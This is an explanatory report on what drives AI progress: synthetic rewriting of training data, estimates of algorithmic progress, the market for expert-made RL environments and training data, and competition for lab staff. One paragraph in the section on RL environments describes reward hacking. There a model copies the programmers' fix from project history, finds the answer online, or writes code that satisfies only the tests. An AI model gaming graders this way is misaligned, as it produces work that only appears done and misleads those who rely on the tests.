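Developers now often ask a model to rewrite existing documents, for example as a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. Basing the new version on a human source limits how far it can drift. Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, measured how much of the training data should be rewrites. They included the compute used for rewriting in the total. They used only web pages archived before 2023, to keep machine-written text out of the originals.

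They summarise three earlier scaling laws, none of which counted that cost. Kang and colleagues (2025) trained over a thousand models with up to 3 billion parameters and found that a mix with about 30% rephrased text gave the best results. Rephrased text alone did worse than natural text. Qin and colleagues (2025) found that the gains from synthetic mathematical text levelled off at around 300 billion tokens. Qin and colleagues (2026) used a scaling law to predict that paraphrasing would stop helping models with more than 7 billion parameters.

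In their first experiment, Roberts and colleagues had plenty of original text and used an existing model with 1.7 billion parameters to do the rewriting. In the second, they had only 5 billion tokens of original text. For each model, they trained a rewriter of the same size on those tokens and a small set of sample rewrites from a stronger model. The best share of rewritten text rose with compute in both experiments.

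| Experiment and test material | Compute | Best share of rewritten text |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful originals, general web text | 3 × 10^18 FLOP | under 10% |
| Plentiful originals, general web text | 10^22 FLOP | 32%, where it levels off |
| Plentiful originals, question answering | projected limit | 77% |
| Plentiful originals, mathematics and code | under 10^20 FLOP | 100% |
| 5 billion tokens, 3-billion-parameter model, general web text | enough for 3 epochs | 13% |
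| 5 billion tokens, 3-billion-parameter model, general web text | enough for 24 epochs | 71% |

The largest model in the first experiment had 22 billion parameters, so it was large enough to test the prediction that paraphrasing stops helping at 7 billion. With 32% rewritten text, its loss averaged 0.983 bits per byte, compared with 1.061 for a model of the same size trained on natural text alone, so the prediction was wrong, at least for this kind of rewriting.

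The average improvement was uneven across types of text. Loss on programming code fell from 1.106 to 0.694, but loss on C4's English web text did not fall. The model that rewrote the text had been trained on 11 trillion tokens, including collections of code and mathematics that the original text in this experiment lacked. Its rewrites passed on some of that material, so they helped mainly by covering what the original text was missing. A laboratory building the world's most capable model has no better-informed model to rewrite its text, so it can't count on the same gain.

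The second experiment is closer to that laboratory's position, because the rewriter had been trained on almost nothing beyond the 5 billion tokens. Models trained only on the original text got worse when the compute budget allowed more than about three epochs. Adding rewrites lowered the loss at all four model sizes, from 550 million to 3 billion parameters. For the largest model, the original text alone remained better on question answering until the budget exceeded six epochs. Rewriting can evidently stretch a fixed supply of text, although it helped less when Roberts and colleagues started from a different web dataset. They suggest that rewriting helps less when the original text is already strong.

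### Small models and an indirect measure

The largest runs in these experiments used about 10^22 FLOP, 1/50,000 of Grok 4's training compute. Researchers can use scaling laws to extrapolate across such gaps, sometimes accurately. Roberts and colleagues predicted the loss of their 22-billion-parameter model to within 1.1% from runs that used at most 1/33 of its compute. But that error is twice the effect that Muennighoff and colleagues found from training for four epochs.

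Formulas that agree on small models can give different results when extrapolated to much larger ones. Lovelace and colleagues also fitted a more detailed version of their penalty, which explained 99% of the variation in their repeated-data runs. For a 300-billion-parameter model trained on 30 trillion tokens for four epochs, the simple version gives a penalty of 0.0007 and the detailed one gives 0.017. Without the penalty, the same formula predicts that the three extra passes would lower the loss by about 0.004. The simple version therefore implies that a developer should repeat the text, while the detailed one implies that it should not. Lovelace and colleagues warn that their results may not hold at frontier scale.

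A lower loss also doesn't guarantee a more capable model. Kim and colleagues found that models with lower loss did score better on three easy science and common-sense benchmarks, which they had not used when choosing their methods. Their best ensemble beat the best model trained with the usual weight decay by about 9% on average. But in two of Lovelace and colleagues' three comparisons between configurations chosen with the older formulas, the model with the lower loss on web text did slightly worse on a set of 19 language tasks.

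Benchmarks of this kind are far easier than the work that developers now want models to do. The loss averages over all tokens, most of them ordinary, so it can hide failures on the few that require expert knowledge or a long chain of reasoning. Researchers also usually measure it right after pretraining, before the reinforcement learning that has produced much of the recent progress. If a shortage of text raises the loss by half a percent, later training might erase the difference or make it matter more, and these experiments don't show which.

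## Experiments on where past gains came from

Another way to judge how much the three shortages matter is to ask what produced the past decade's gains. If they came mainly from better data, further progress depends on finding or making still better data. If they came from researchers' ideas, it depends on having enough able researchers. If they came mostly from scale, meaning larger models and longer training, progress could continue for a while with few able researchers and little improvement in data, as long as compute kept growing.

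### Measuring what compute does not explain

Researchers cannot observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate how much of the improvement in AI models came from extra training compute and credit the rest to algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues compare this remainder to the Solow residual, the part of economic growth left after economists subtract the contributions of labour and capital. The remainder includes everything apart from compute that improves a model, so better training text counts as algorithmic progress.

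The usual baseline comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They collected test results for 231 models published between 2012 and 2023 and fitted a version of Hoffmann's scaling law in which parameters (N) and text (D) become more useful every year:

N' = N × e^(g × t) and D' = D × e^(h × t)

Here t is the number of years since a reference date, and g and h are the rates of improvement. If h is 0.7, a token doubles in value each year. Combining the two rates, Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, or fell 2.8-fold each year. Their 95% range was 5 to 14 months, and the published version has a 90% range of 2 to 22 months. Between 2014 and 2023 this compounds to a 22,000-fold gain, although they never observed a gain that large between two models. Physical compute grew about a million-fold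 over the same years.

This method can't separate the effect of better data from that of better ideas. The rate h rises whether developers train on better text or design models that learn more from the same text. Ho and colleagues list this among the limits of their work.

Their results also show that scaling depends partly on data. They attributed 81% of the improvement between a 2012 model and GPT-3 to scaling, but 32 of those 81 percentage points came from training on more text. A developer that runs out of text can't repeat that part of the gain.

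### Why the yearly estimates differ

Later estimates range from less than 2 to about 60 times a year, partly because they measure different things. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 38 benchmarks into one capability score and estimated how much the compute needed for each score fell over time. One of them later gave a higher best guess, which includes post-training, in a newsletter article expressing his own view (see Epoch AI below). *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), tracked the model that reached each level of capability with the least training compute. *The Price of Progress* (2025) concerns the cost of running models, not training them. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* held the data and model size fixed.

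| Source | Yearly improvement | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | 2.8 times | Pretraining compute for a given loss |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times (range 1 to 50) | Training compute for a given capability score |
| Epoch AI newsletter | 10 times (range 2 to 50) | All training compute, including post-training |
| MIRI | 60 times | Training compute to match an earlier capability level |
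| *The Price of Progress* | 3 times | Cost of running a model, after removing cheaper hardware |
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Training efficiency with fixed data and model size |

Even estimates of the same quantity depend heavily on statistical choices. In the 2025 work, Ho and colleagues used three generations of Meta's Llama models to estimate how much capability rises with compute when nothing else changes. The estimate from Llama 2 implied yearly progress of 4 times, and the estimate from Llama 3.1 implied 20 times.

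Estimates based on a single performance level also depend on which level is chosen. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) found that the compute needed for 60% accuracy in image recognition halved every 7.7 months, while that for 88% halved in about three weeks.

A more basic problem is that developers don't choose their datasets at random. If those with weaker methods compensated by using more text, a statistical model would underestimate the value of text and attribute too much of the improvement to the passage of time. Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) compared the 2024 estimate with experiments that held algorithms fixed. Its preliminary result was that the estimate could overstate the rate of progress about ninefold, in which case a halving time of 8 months would become 6 years.

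### Old models with new data

Experiments avoid this problem because the experimenter chooses the data and the algorithm. One published in September 2026 paired each of seven model recipes (the model's design and training settings) with each of seven public text collections, spanning 2019 to 2025. The recipes ranged from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, an open model from the research institute Ai2. The text collections ranged from OpenWebText, about 9 billion tokens from pages that Reddit users had recommended, to UltraFineWeb, which is much larger and more carefully filtered.

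The experimenters trained models with between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. They couldn't compare losses fairly across datasets, so they scored the models on ten relatively easy benchmarks. At the largest budget, moving from the 2019 text to the 2025 text helped as much as a 12.0-fold increase in compute, and moving from the 2019 recipe to the 2025 recipe helped as much as a 3.7-fold increase.

If these gains were independent, making both changes would be equivalent to having about 44 times the compute (12.0 × 3.7). But the experimenters also reported a joint gain of 1.57 times a year, which compounds to only 15 times over six years. The error ranges are too narrow to explain the difference, since the top of the joint range gives 20 times and the bottoms of the two separate ranges multiply to 26.

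The experimenters nevertheless described the gains as mostly independent, because adding one effect for each recipe to one for each text collection explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores. This is weak evidence, since large separate effects can explain most of the variation across 49 combinations even if the gains overlap heavily where both the recipe and the text are new. The experimenters also trained each combination only once for this test, at a smaller budget than the one behind the 12.0 and 3.7 figures.

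Because the gains overlap, the credit each change gets depends on which is made first. If the better text comes first, it is equivalent to using 12 times as much compute, and the new recipe multiplies that gain by only 1.25. If the recipe comes first, it is equivalent to 3.7 times as much compute, and the text multiplies that gain by about 4. These results are consistent with the claim that data contributed more, though only slightly more when the recipe comes first, but they contradict the claim that the two gains are independent.

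Researchers made most of the newer collections by extracting, filtering and sorting existing Common Crawl pages to get a better selection. This took skilled work more than new writing, so a shortage of text wouldn't necessarily have prevented even a large gain from data. Gains of this kind can't continue forever, because a fixed archive contains only so many good pages.

The gain from selection may also shrink as models grow. The largest of these runs used one fifty-millionth of Grok 4's training compute, and Sedova and colleagues found that the best filter becomes less strict as compute grows. In *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025), the best filter kept only the top 3% of pages in small runs, but was projected to keep 10% of one web dataset and 30% of another in a run of 10^23 FLOP. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri and Duchi, 2026) found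 evidence that, with enough compute and limited text, no existing filter would beat training on unfiltered Common Crawl.

The results also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Models trained on the Pile, a varied collection that includes patents, court opinions and computer code, did worse than those trained on the far smaller OpenWebText. The tests were mostly multiple-choice questions in ordinary English, so that variety did little to raise scores. A programming test could have produced quite different figures for the value of data.

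### Innovations that work better at larger scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested individual innovations to try to explain the 22,000-fold gain. Most were changes to the Transformer, the network design that Google researchers introduced in 2017 and that most language models now use. They took a small modern Transformer, replaced one component at a time with an older version, and measured how much extra compute the model needed to reach the same loss.

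Most of the gains were small. A better way of encoding word order improved efficiency by 44%, and a newer activation function, one of the model's basic mathematical operations, by 17%. Changing how the learning rate falls during training made a difference of less than 5%. The gains also overlapped. Based on multiplying the separate results, a modern Transformer should have been 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, the older type of network that Transformers replaced, but the measured figure was 7.9.

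Gundlach and colleagues then trained both types of network at several sizes and found that the Transformer's advantage grew with compute. They described each with a formula of this form:

L − E = A × C^(−a)

L − E is the part of the loss that training can remove, C is training compute, and A and a are constants. The exponent a was 0.093 for the Transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM, so ten times the compute cuts the removable loss by 19% in a Transformer and 14% in an LSTM. The LSTM needs about 24 times the compute to get the same 19% cut, so its compute disadvantage grows 2.4-fold with every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute.

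The other gain that grew with scale came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI advised developers to use extra compute mainly for larger models. Under their rule, a developer with ten times the compute would use 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. Under the 20-token rule, which replaced this advice in 2022, both grow at the same rate. The mistake reduced efficiency only slightly in small runs but much more in large ones.

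Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a total gain of 3,360 times over an LSTM for a typical notable model of 2023, trained with 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP. Because the individual gains multiply, the table uses a logarithmic scale to divide the total into shares that add up.

| Source of the gain | Improvement | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with the Transformer | 352 times | 72% |
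| Balancing parameters and text | 3.7 times | 16% |
| All other innovations counted | 2.6 times | 12% |

At 10^16 FLOP, the total gain from algorithms was only about 20-fold. Measured efficiency can therefore rise steadily without new discoveries if a few old ideas help more as compute grows.

Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the consequence with an extreme case. The usual model sets capability equal to A × T, where A is the quality of algorithms and T is training compute. Their alternative is min(A, T) × T, so better algorithms raise capability only while A is below T. With A at 1,000 and T at 10, doubling T quadruples capability, while doubling A has no effect. A laboratory in that position could lose many of its researchers and hardly slow down, at least until its compute caught up with its algorithms.

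The real case is less extreme, and ideas still mattered, because without the Transformer the same growth in compute would have produced much smaller gains. But a laboratory needs very few ideas that important, so the number of researchers making small improvements may matter less than the yearly rates suggest. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* adds that compute can substitute for some research taste. When an innovation's advantage grows with scale, a large enough experiment makes the advantage obvious even if researchers implement the innovation badly.

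The gain from balancing parameters and text also depends on the supply of data. Following Hoffmann's rule requires more text as compute grows, so a developer that has run out of text can't keep following it. A data shortage would then erase some of the gain that the usual accounts credit to an idea.

The exact numbers are very uncertain. The largest Transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million parameters and needed roughly 2 × 10^17 FLOP, so the estimate for 2023 extrapolates the curves across almost five orders of magnitude of compute. If the difference between the two exponents were 25% larger or smaller, the total gain could range from 485 to 35,860 times, even with the curves fixed to the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP. The two large innovations still accounted for most of the gain in these checks.

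Gundlach and colleagues may also have underestimated some later innovations. They credited mixture-of-experts designs with a constant twofold gain, based on earlier studies. Forethought cites two other studies that found gains of 7 and 20 times, which grew with compute. Using these larger gains would raise the total but also strengthen the case that scale matters.

Evidence from finished models supports the same conclusion. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) reports that the compute used for the top-scoring models in its data rose nearly 5,000-fold, far more than the estimated gains from better methods. Shared technical progress and companies' own methods mattered more for the smallest models that reached a given score. Companies building cheap small models may therefore face different limits from those building the most capable models.

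### Is most algorithmic progress really data progress?

An essay from 2025 made the strongest claim for data, and the Epoch AI newsletter describes it as the best argument for that position. The essay points out that Alibaba's Qwen3 has nearly the same architecture and training setup as Meta's older Llama 2 but performs far better. Developers had moved from lightly filtered web pages to curated and synthetic material aimed at the tasks they wanted models to do. On this view, forecasters call the resulting gains algorithmic progress only because they use that term for all gains not explained by compute.

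The comparison is suggestive, but it doesn't hold compute fixed. Qwen3's dataset was larger as well as better, and training on more text takes more compute. The essay relied on professional experience rather than measurements, and proposed settling the question by testing every combination of old and new recipes with old and new data. The September 2026 experiment did this on a small scale, and its results supported the direction of the claim.

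Synthetic data makes efficiency gains harder to measure. The Epoch AI newsletter gives the example of DistilBERT, a small model trained to imitate a larger one called BERT. It kept 97% of BERT's capabilities with 3% of the training compute, but this apparent thirtyfold gain in efficiency leaves out the compute used to train BERT. As with rewritten text, this gain is not available to a laboratory building the most capable model. Some yearly estimates also exclude distilled models, which are trained to imitate larger ones, and still show rapid progress.

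Measured differences between web datasets have usually been modest. In a comparison that Gundlach and colleagues cite, most historical datasets were within a factor of three of one another in runs of 10^20 to 10^22 FLOP. However, the developers of one new dataset claimed a tenfold gain. Gundlach and colleagues did not test any datasets themselves, and they acknowledge that newer ones such as UltraFineWeb could have a larger effect.

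Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, split a known cost reduction into possible sources. Training a model to GPT-2's level cost about $43,000 in 2019 and $73 seven years later with a program called nanochat, a roughly 600-fold drop. He suggested factors of 6 for cheaper hardware, 5 for better learning algorithms, 2.5 for engineering and 8 for better data. These multiply to 600, but he guessed most of them to see whether his account was plausible, and other combinations would fit equally well.

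Recent progress is some further evidence that past gains came from better data. According to the Epoch AI newsletter, capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. Better data can explain that more easily than innovations that need ever larger training runs. Reinforcement learning can also explain it, but none of these experiments included it.

### Frontier models and reinforcement learning

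Small pretraining experiments would probably miss most of the value of reinforcement learning. A model learns from rewards only if it sometimes succeeds, and a very small model almost never solves a hard problem. Forethought considers it likely that the gains from this training grow with scale, but found no study that measures how they change with compute. Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, improved performance about as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, but a test on GPT-2-sized models could have shown no benefit.

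Reinforcement learning also makes it harder to separate the contributions of data and ideas. A set of programming tasks with automatic graders counts as data, while the method of learning from the rewards counts as an algorithmic idea. Neither produces gains without the other, so splitting the credit between them would be largely arbitrary.

Measures of compute efficiency also leave out much of what researchers do at the frontier. Some changes to model design barely improve efficiency in a small run but stop a large one from failing partway through. Engineers also have to keep chips busy as clusters grow. Byrnes points out that if the share of computing power in use falls from 60% to 40% on a larger cluster and engineers restore it to 60%, an outsider sees only more compute, not algorithmic progress. A shortage of people who can do this work would slow progress, even though their contribution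 is usually counted as a gain from scale.

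## What laboratories pay for expert-made training data

A laboratory that runs short of useful data can pay people to make more. Reinforcement learning needs a steady supply of problems with reliable marking, and the web has far fewer of these than pages of text. AI companies now buy such problems in a large and fast-growing market, where prices give some indication of how scarce the problems are.

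### From labels to whole tasks

Fortune (2024) reported that by August 2024 companies were hiring doctors, lawyers and scientists to label data, which drove up the cost. OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, then learned from mathematics and programming problems with answers that a computer could check. Kourabi and Patel (2026), in *RL Environments and RL for Science*, claim that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If they are right, 18 months of OpenAI's progress came from post-training, and extra web text contributed little.

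Experts contribute to post-training by writing demonstrations, which are worked solutions for the model to imitate. They write rubrics, which list criteria for marking open-ended answers, and another model often does the marking. They also help build RL environments, in which the model attempts a task and receives a score.

For Epoch AI's newsletter, Barber and Denain (2026) interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and at start-ups that sell environments. The first environments covered mathematics and code because these are easy to mark. Demand for code environments remained strong, and the interviewees also saw significant growth in environments for office work, such as filing reports, building spreadsheets and updating customer records.

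### Inside one environment

In a typical programming task, the model must fix a bug in a real software project. The environment contains a copy of the project from before its programmers fixed the bug, along with tools for reading files, editing them and running commands. The grader runs the project's tests. An attempt succeeds if the tests that failed because of the bug now pass and the other tests still pass.

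The model attempts the same task many times, and training strengthens what the successful attempts did differently. If all attempts succeed or all fail, there is nothing to compare, so the model learns nothing. Interviewees therefore wanted the model to succeed at least 2% or 3% of the time. At 2%, a batch of 64 attempts has a 73% chance of containing at least one success. Once the model succeeds about 70% of the time, a laboratory may drop the task.

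Tasks therefore become less useful over time in a way that web text does not. Jerry Wu, who runs the environment company Halluminate, said that his environments must double in complexity every six to eight months to remain useful (Shao, 2026, *Nine-Person Halluminate Raises $30 Million*). Wu sells these environments, but his estimate follows from how the training works.

The model can also earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. If the copy of the project includes its later history, the model can look up the programmers' fix and paste it in. It might also find the solution online, or write code that gives the right answer only in the cases that the tests cover. Training then makes the model more likely to cheat again. The builders have to close each loophole, run the model again and read what it did, often many times.

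Much of the human skill goes into the grader, which has to accept every correct fix and reject every wrong one. Someone may also have to solve the task without seeing the answer, to prove it can be solved. Even good tests can't distinguish an elegant fix from a clumsy one that will cause trouble later.

Other professions have no equivalent of a software test. Halluminate's benchmark for company acquisitions contains 88 tasks that deal professionals wrote and reviewed. In one, the model has to mark up a contract using 160 files, 21 emails and four sets of meeting notes, while the terms of the deal keep changing. An expert has to work out which changes belong in the final document and which clauses must stay unchanged. The best of seven frontier models averaged 51%.

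### Prices and quality control

The interviewees gave Barber and Denain broadly consistent prices. The figure for a simple website copy comes from Kourabi and Patel.

| Item | Typical price |
|---|---|
| One task | $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Simple copy of a website | about $20,000 |
| Faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| One vendor's contract | six or seven figures a quarter |
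| Exclusive rights | 4 to 5 times the non-exclusive price |

*The data industry is still immature*, a set of personal notes, gives a higher price for some environments, at over $1 million each. The price may be higher because "environment" can mean either one simulated program or a large package of tasks.

Mechanize, which makes training environments, estimates that a laboratory spends about $2,400 on compute for each task during training. If a cheap task has a faulty grader, the laboratory can waste more than ten times the task's price on compute, so laboratories have good reason to pay for quality.

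Interviewees said quality was also the hardest thing to maintain as production grew. One founder said finding experts was fairly easy, and the main bottleneck was managing them and checking their work. Contractors may use a chatbot to do the work, and many of the website copies on the market have too many bugs to be useful. The best task writers know a profession and have long experience of where current models fail, and few people have both. Another founder said the company could sell more tasks, and the only obstacle was the difficulty of producing them at the required standard.

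That is direct evidence of a constraint, because it means laboratories would buy more good tasks at current prices. But the evidence comes from a small group of people, many of whom sell environments and benefit if buyers think good ones are rare.

### How much laboratories spend

There are no good statistics on what laboratories pay for expert-made training data, as *Feeding the machine* (2025) points out. It gives a rough estimate of the total from investors and industry insiders. *A Stargate for Data* (Depue, 2026) gives a different total without explaining how it was calculated. Reports about individual laboratories, including one about OpenAI from the news site ForkLog, describe planned spending, which may differ from what the companies actually spent. The best-documented figures are for Mercor, which recruits experts for AI laboratories. The Information took them from a financial document,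 and *The AI "data factory" behind OpenAI and Anthropic* (Zhidongxi, 2026) summarises its report in Chinese.

| Period | Amount | What it measures | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | about $1 billion | OpenAI's planned spending on experts and environments | ForkLog |
| Year from September 2025 | over $1 billion | Spending on environments that Anthropic had discussed | The Information, cited by Barber and Denain |
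| 2025 | over $10 billion | Laboratories' total spending on data | *Feeding the machine* |
| 2026 | about $7 billion a year | Vendors' total sales, without laboratories' in-house work | Depue |
| January to June 2026 | $614 million | Mercor's revenue, 91% of it from model developers | Zhidongxi |
| June 2026 | $2 billion a year | Mercor's revenue that month, as an annual rate | Zhidongxi |

The two industry totals can't show a trend, because the later one is lower but also covers less. Vendor revenues offer a partial check on Depue's total. Kourabi and Patel put the annual sales of Surge, another large vendor, at close to $1 billion in January 2026. Surge's sales and Mercor's $2 billion together make up less than half of Depue's total, so dozens of smaller companies would have to supply the rest.

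Mercor's growth rate is also unclear. Zhidongxi reports that the company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was 70% higher than a year earlier and exceeded its revenue for all of 2025. Both can be true only if revenue fell in the second half of 2025, which seems unlikely for a company expanding so quickly.

### Data and compute budgets

Laboratories spend far more on compute than on data. Barber and Denain cite a projection that OpenAI would spend around $19 billion on research and development compute in 2026, about twice what it spent in 2025. The $1 billion it planned to spend on data in 2025 was therefore about a tenth of its spending on research and development compute that year.

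The proportion at Anthropic looks similar. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates from the filing that the company spent at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. Anthropic had discussed spending $1 billion on environments over a year. If it did, half of that amount, to match the six-month period, would be about 8% of the compute figure.

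Daniel Kang concludes the opposite in *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. The answer depends on whether the comparison counts all research compute or only final training runs. Denain and Wu found that final training runs took 9.6% of OpenAI's research compute spending in 2024. If that share held in 2025, the final runs cost about $0.9 billion, roughly as much as the planned spending on data. Experiments account for most of the gap between data and compute budgets.

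The gap between spending on compute and spending on expert-made data is probably widening. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that spending on compute is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. According to ForkLog, OpenAI planned to raise its spending on experts and environments to $8 billion by 2030, an increase of only about 50% a year.

### Does high spending mean that data are scarce?

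High spending on expert-made data may only mean that the data is valuable and available to buy. If a shortage of it were limiting AI progress, prices would rise steeply while supply barely grew.

Some prices have risen. ForkLog reported that about 20% of the contractors at Labelbox, a vendor that supplies OpenAI, earned over $90 an hour, and that rates for top experts were likely to reach $150 to $250 within eighteen months. In October 2026, PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* reported that recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys. But an advertised rate for one kind of specialist isn't comparable with the earnings of a whole workforce, and the work has become harder. Nobody has published prices for the same kind of task over time.

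The supply of environments has also grown quickly. Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 companies selling them by January 2026. Investors have kept funding the field, as Dina (2026) reported in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents* and Stanciuc (2026) in *Plato raises $16M to build fake offices*. Kourabi and Patel believe Anthropic buys from more than a dozen such companies partly to make their products interchangeable and push prices down.

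There also seem to be plenty of experts. *Mercor pays over $1 million a day to experts* (Minfin, February 2026), a Ukrainian summary of reporting by Business Insider, put Mercor's payments at more than $1.5 million a day to over 30,000 contractors. That averages about $50 per contractor per day, for work paying up to $100 an hour, so most of them can't have been working full days. But some may not want more hours, and few may have a particular skill.

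Mercor's gross margin, the share of revenue left after direct costs such as contractors' pay, rose from about 27% in 2025 to 33% in the second quarter of 2026. This suggests that the ability to organise the work is scarcer than expertise. If expertise had been scarcer, experts could have demanded a larger share of the revenue, and the margin should have fallen. A shift towards selling software environments could also explain the rise.

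This evidence suggests that expert-made data are expensive, but that laboratories can still get much more of them by spending more. The data take time to produce and are not always as good as the laboratories want, which may slow progress in some fields.

### The case for spending as much on data as on compute

Depue thinks that spending is still far too low. He argues that laboratories should spend nearly as much on data as on compute, and expects data budgets to exceed $100 billion a year by 2030. He reasons that models improve when developers increase model size and data together, but free public text is nearly exhausted and hard tasks are running out too. Much of what a model would need to do a whole job is in companies' private files or employees' heads and was never on the web. Better sample efficiency would not solve this, because a model cannot learn a procedure that nobody has recorded.

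He also expects the last pieces of data to be the most valuable. A system that can do 99% of a job still needs a person to work alongside it, so data that teach it the final 1% could justify a very high price.

Depue's argument from scaling laws is weak, because those laws concern quantities of data and compute, not money. They held even while developers got most of their web text almost free and spent billions on chips. Data budgets would catch up with compute budgets only if data became much more expensive relative to compute and remained hard to replace. Even Depue's forecast, from $7 billion in 2026 to $100 billion in 2030, is slightly less than a doubling each year. Data would therefore take a shrinking share of spending unless the growth of compute budgets slowed sharply. It may well slow, since four more years of tripling would multiply those budgets by 81.

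His point about missing knowledge is stronger, but it concerns how soon AI can automate the economy. A shortage of accounting records can keep models bad at accounting while they continue to improve at mathematics and programming. One reader replied to the essay that companies have strong reasons to withhold such records from laboratories, and that models able to learn on the job could use them without the records leaving the company. The Decoder's *Two startups want to replace how AI learns* describes two companies raising hundreds of millions of dollars to build models that need far less data. One of the companies is aiming for a hundredfold reduction.

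### Tasks that models build

Another reply to Depue is that models can increasingly make the tasks themselves. Kourabi and Patel describe SWE-rebench, an automated process that began with 450,000 changes that programmers had proposed to public software projects. A language model wrote instructions for installing each project. The process kept a change only if at least one test failed without it, all the failing tests passed with it, and no other test broke. This left 21,336 usable tasks, fewer than 5% of the original changes. DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a similar number of coding tasks taken from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. At $2,000 each, DeepSeek's tasks would have cost about $50 million.

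A related method, SWE-smith, uses a model to insert bugs into working code and keeps those that make an existing test fail. It doesn't need a record of past repairs, so one project can supply many tasks, although the bugs may be less realistic than those programmers make.

Both methods reuse tests that people had already written, and few professions have similar tests. Some companies have models write rubrics for other fields, but in early 2026 people still wrote most rubrics, and laboratories mainly bought human work. A model that can't identify a good acquisition contract is also unlikely to write a reliable rubric for one.

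Automation may change what experts do before it reduces demand for them. Foody claims in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He runs Mercor and was announcing a $750 million investment in it, so he has an interest in saying so. *Mercor Raises $750 Million for AI Training Platform* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that Mercor spends three times as much on running AI models as on its employees' salaries, which suggests that even a company selling human expertise relies heavily on automation.

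Automated task-writing helps least when the answer has to come from a physical experiment. Kourabi and Patel note that a single biology experiment can take hours and cost hundreds or thousands of dollars, while a model can attempt a coding task 64 times for very little money. Some companies are building robotic laboratories to produce experimental data in volume, but many biological processes take days no matter how much of the surrounding work a laboratory automates.

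## What pay, staffing and computing records show about talent

AI laboratories also pay their own staff very well. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* reports that Anthropic spent $1.7 billion on personnel in the third quarter of 2026, or about $322,000 for each of its roughly 5,300 employees. Nearly two-thirds of this spending was stock. Pay at this level suggests that able researchers are scarce. Whether the scarcity slows progress depends on how many people laboratories manage to hire and how much research each extra person would add.

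### Head counts

Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies*, apparently from late 2023, reported that Anthropic grew from 85 to 300 employees within a year, and OpenAI from 375 to 770. Anthropic grew about 2.7-fold a year from the end of 2024, when it had about 940 employees, to 30 September 2026, when it had 5,300, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. OpenAI had 4,500 employees in early 2026, having roughly doubled in size each year since late 2023, and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of 2026, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI plans to nearly double its workforce by 2026*.

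A company that adds more than 4,000 people in 21 months does not have a general shortage of applicants. It could still be short of researchers, because these totals count all employees. OpenAI's planned hires included salespeople and specialists who help customers install its products, so its research staff may be growing more slowly than the company as a whole. The totals also don't show whether the newest researchers are as good as the earlier ones.

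OpenAI's computing power has grown faster than its staff. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the company had the equivalent of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at the end of 2023 and 1.7 million two years later, growing about fourfold a year. Computing power per employee roughly tripled over those two years. This could be because OpenAI could not find enough good researchers, or just because chips were a better use of money.

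### Competition for a small group

The most lavish offers go to a small number of well-known people. When Meta rebuilt its AI division in 2025, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, hand-delivered soup to leading researchers and offered them what Epoch AI calls "enormous compensation packages". Several of the people Meta hired soon left, some for OpenAI, according to Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*. In one month of 2026, Google lost Noam Shazeer to OpenAI and John Jumper, who had won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry, to Anthropic. Lilian Weng became the fourth co-founder to leave the start-up Thinking Machines within a year. She said the role was taking a toll on her health, and reportedly rejoined OpenAI days later.

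When Shazeer moves from Google to OpenAI, the field has the same number of researchers as before, but the move may still be worth a huge sum to the company that hires him. Suppose two companies have equal chances of winning a market worth $100 billion, and hiring one researcher away from the other raises a company's chance from 50% to 51%. The hire is worth up to $1 billion to that company, at the rival's expense, even if AI progress as a whole doesn't speed up. Very high offers can therefore come from a close race between companies as well as from a shortage of talent that holds back research.

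Moves between companies can affect the total in other ways. Researchers bring ideas that their new employer would otherwise have to rediscover. They may also get more done with better equipment, and Axios reports that top researchers care deeply about access to computing power. But a departure can interrupt a project that depended on a team's shared knowledge. Nobody has measured whether the gains outweigh the disruption.

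Hiring from outside the frontier laboratories adds to their combined talent, though some of it takes people away from other useful work. More than 400 former Apple employees now work at OpenAI. In 2025 Anthropic hired the three founders and most of the engineers and researchers of HumanLoop, a London start-up that built tools for testing language models, according to City AM's *Anthropic*.

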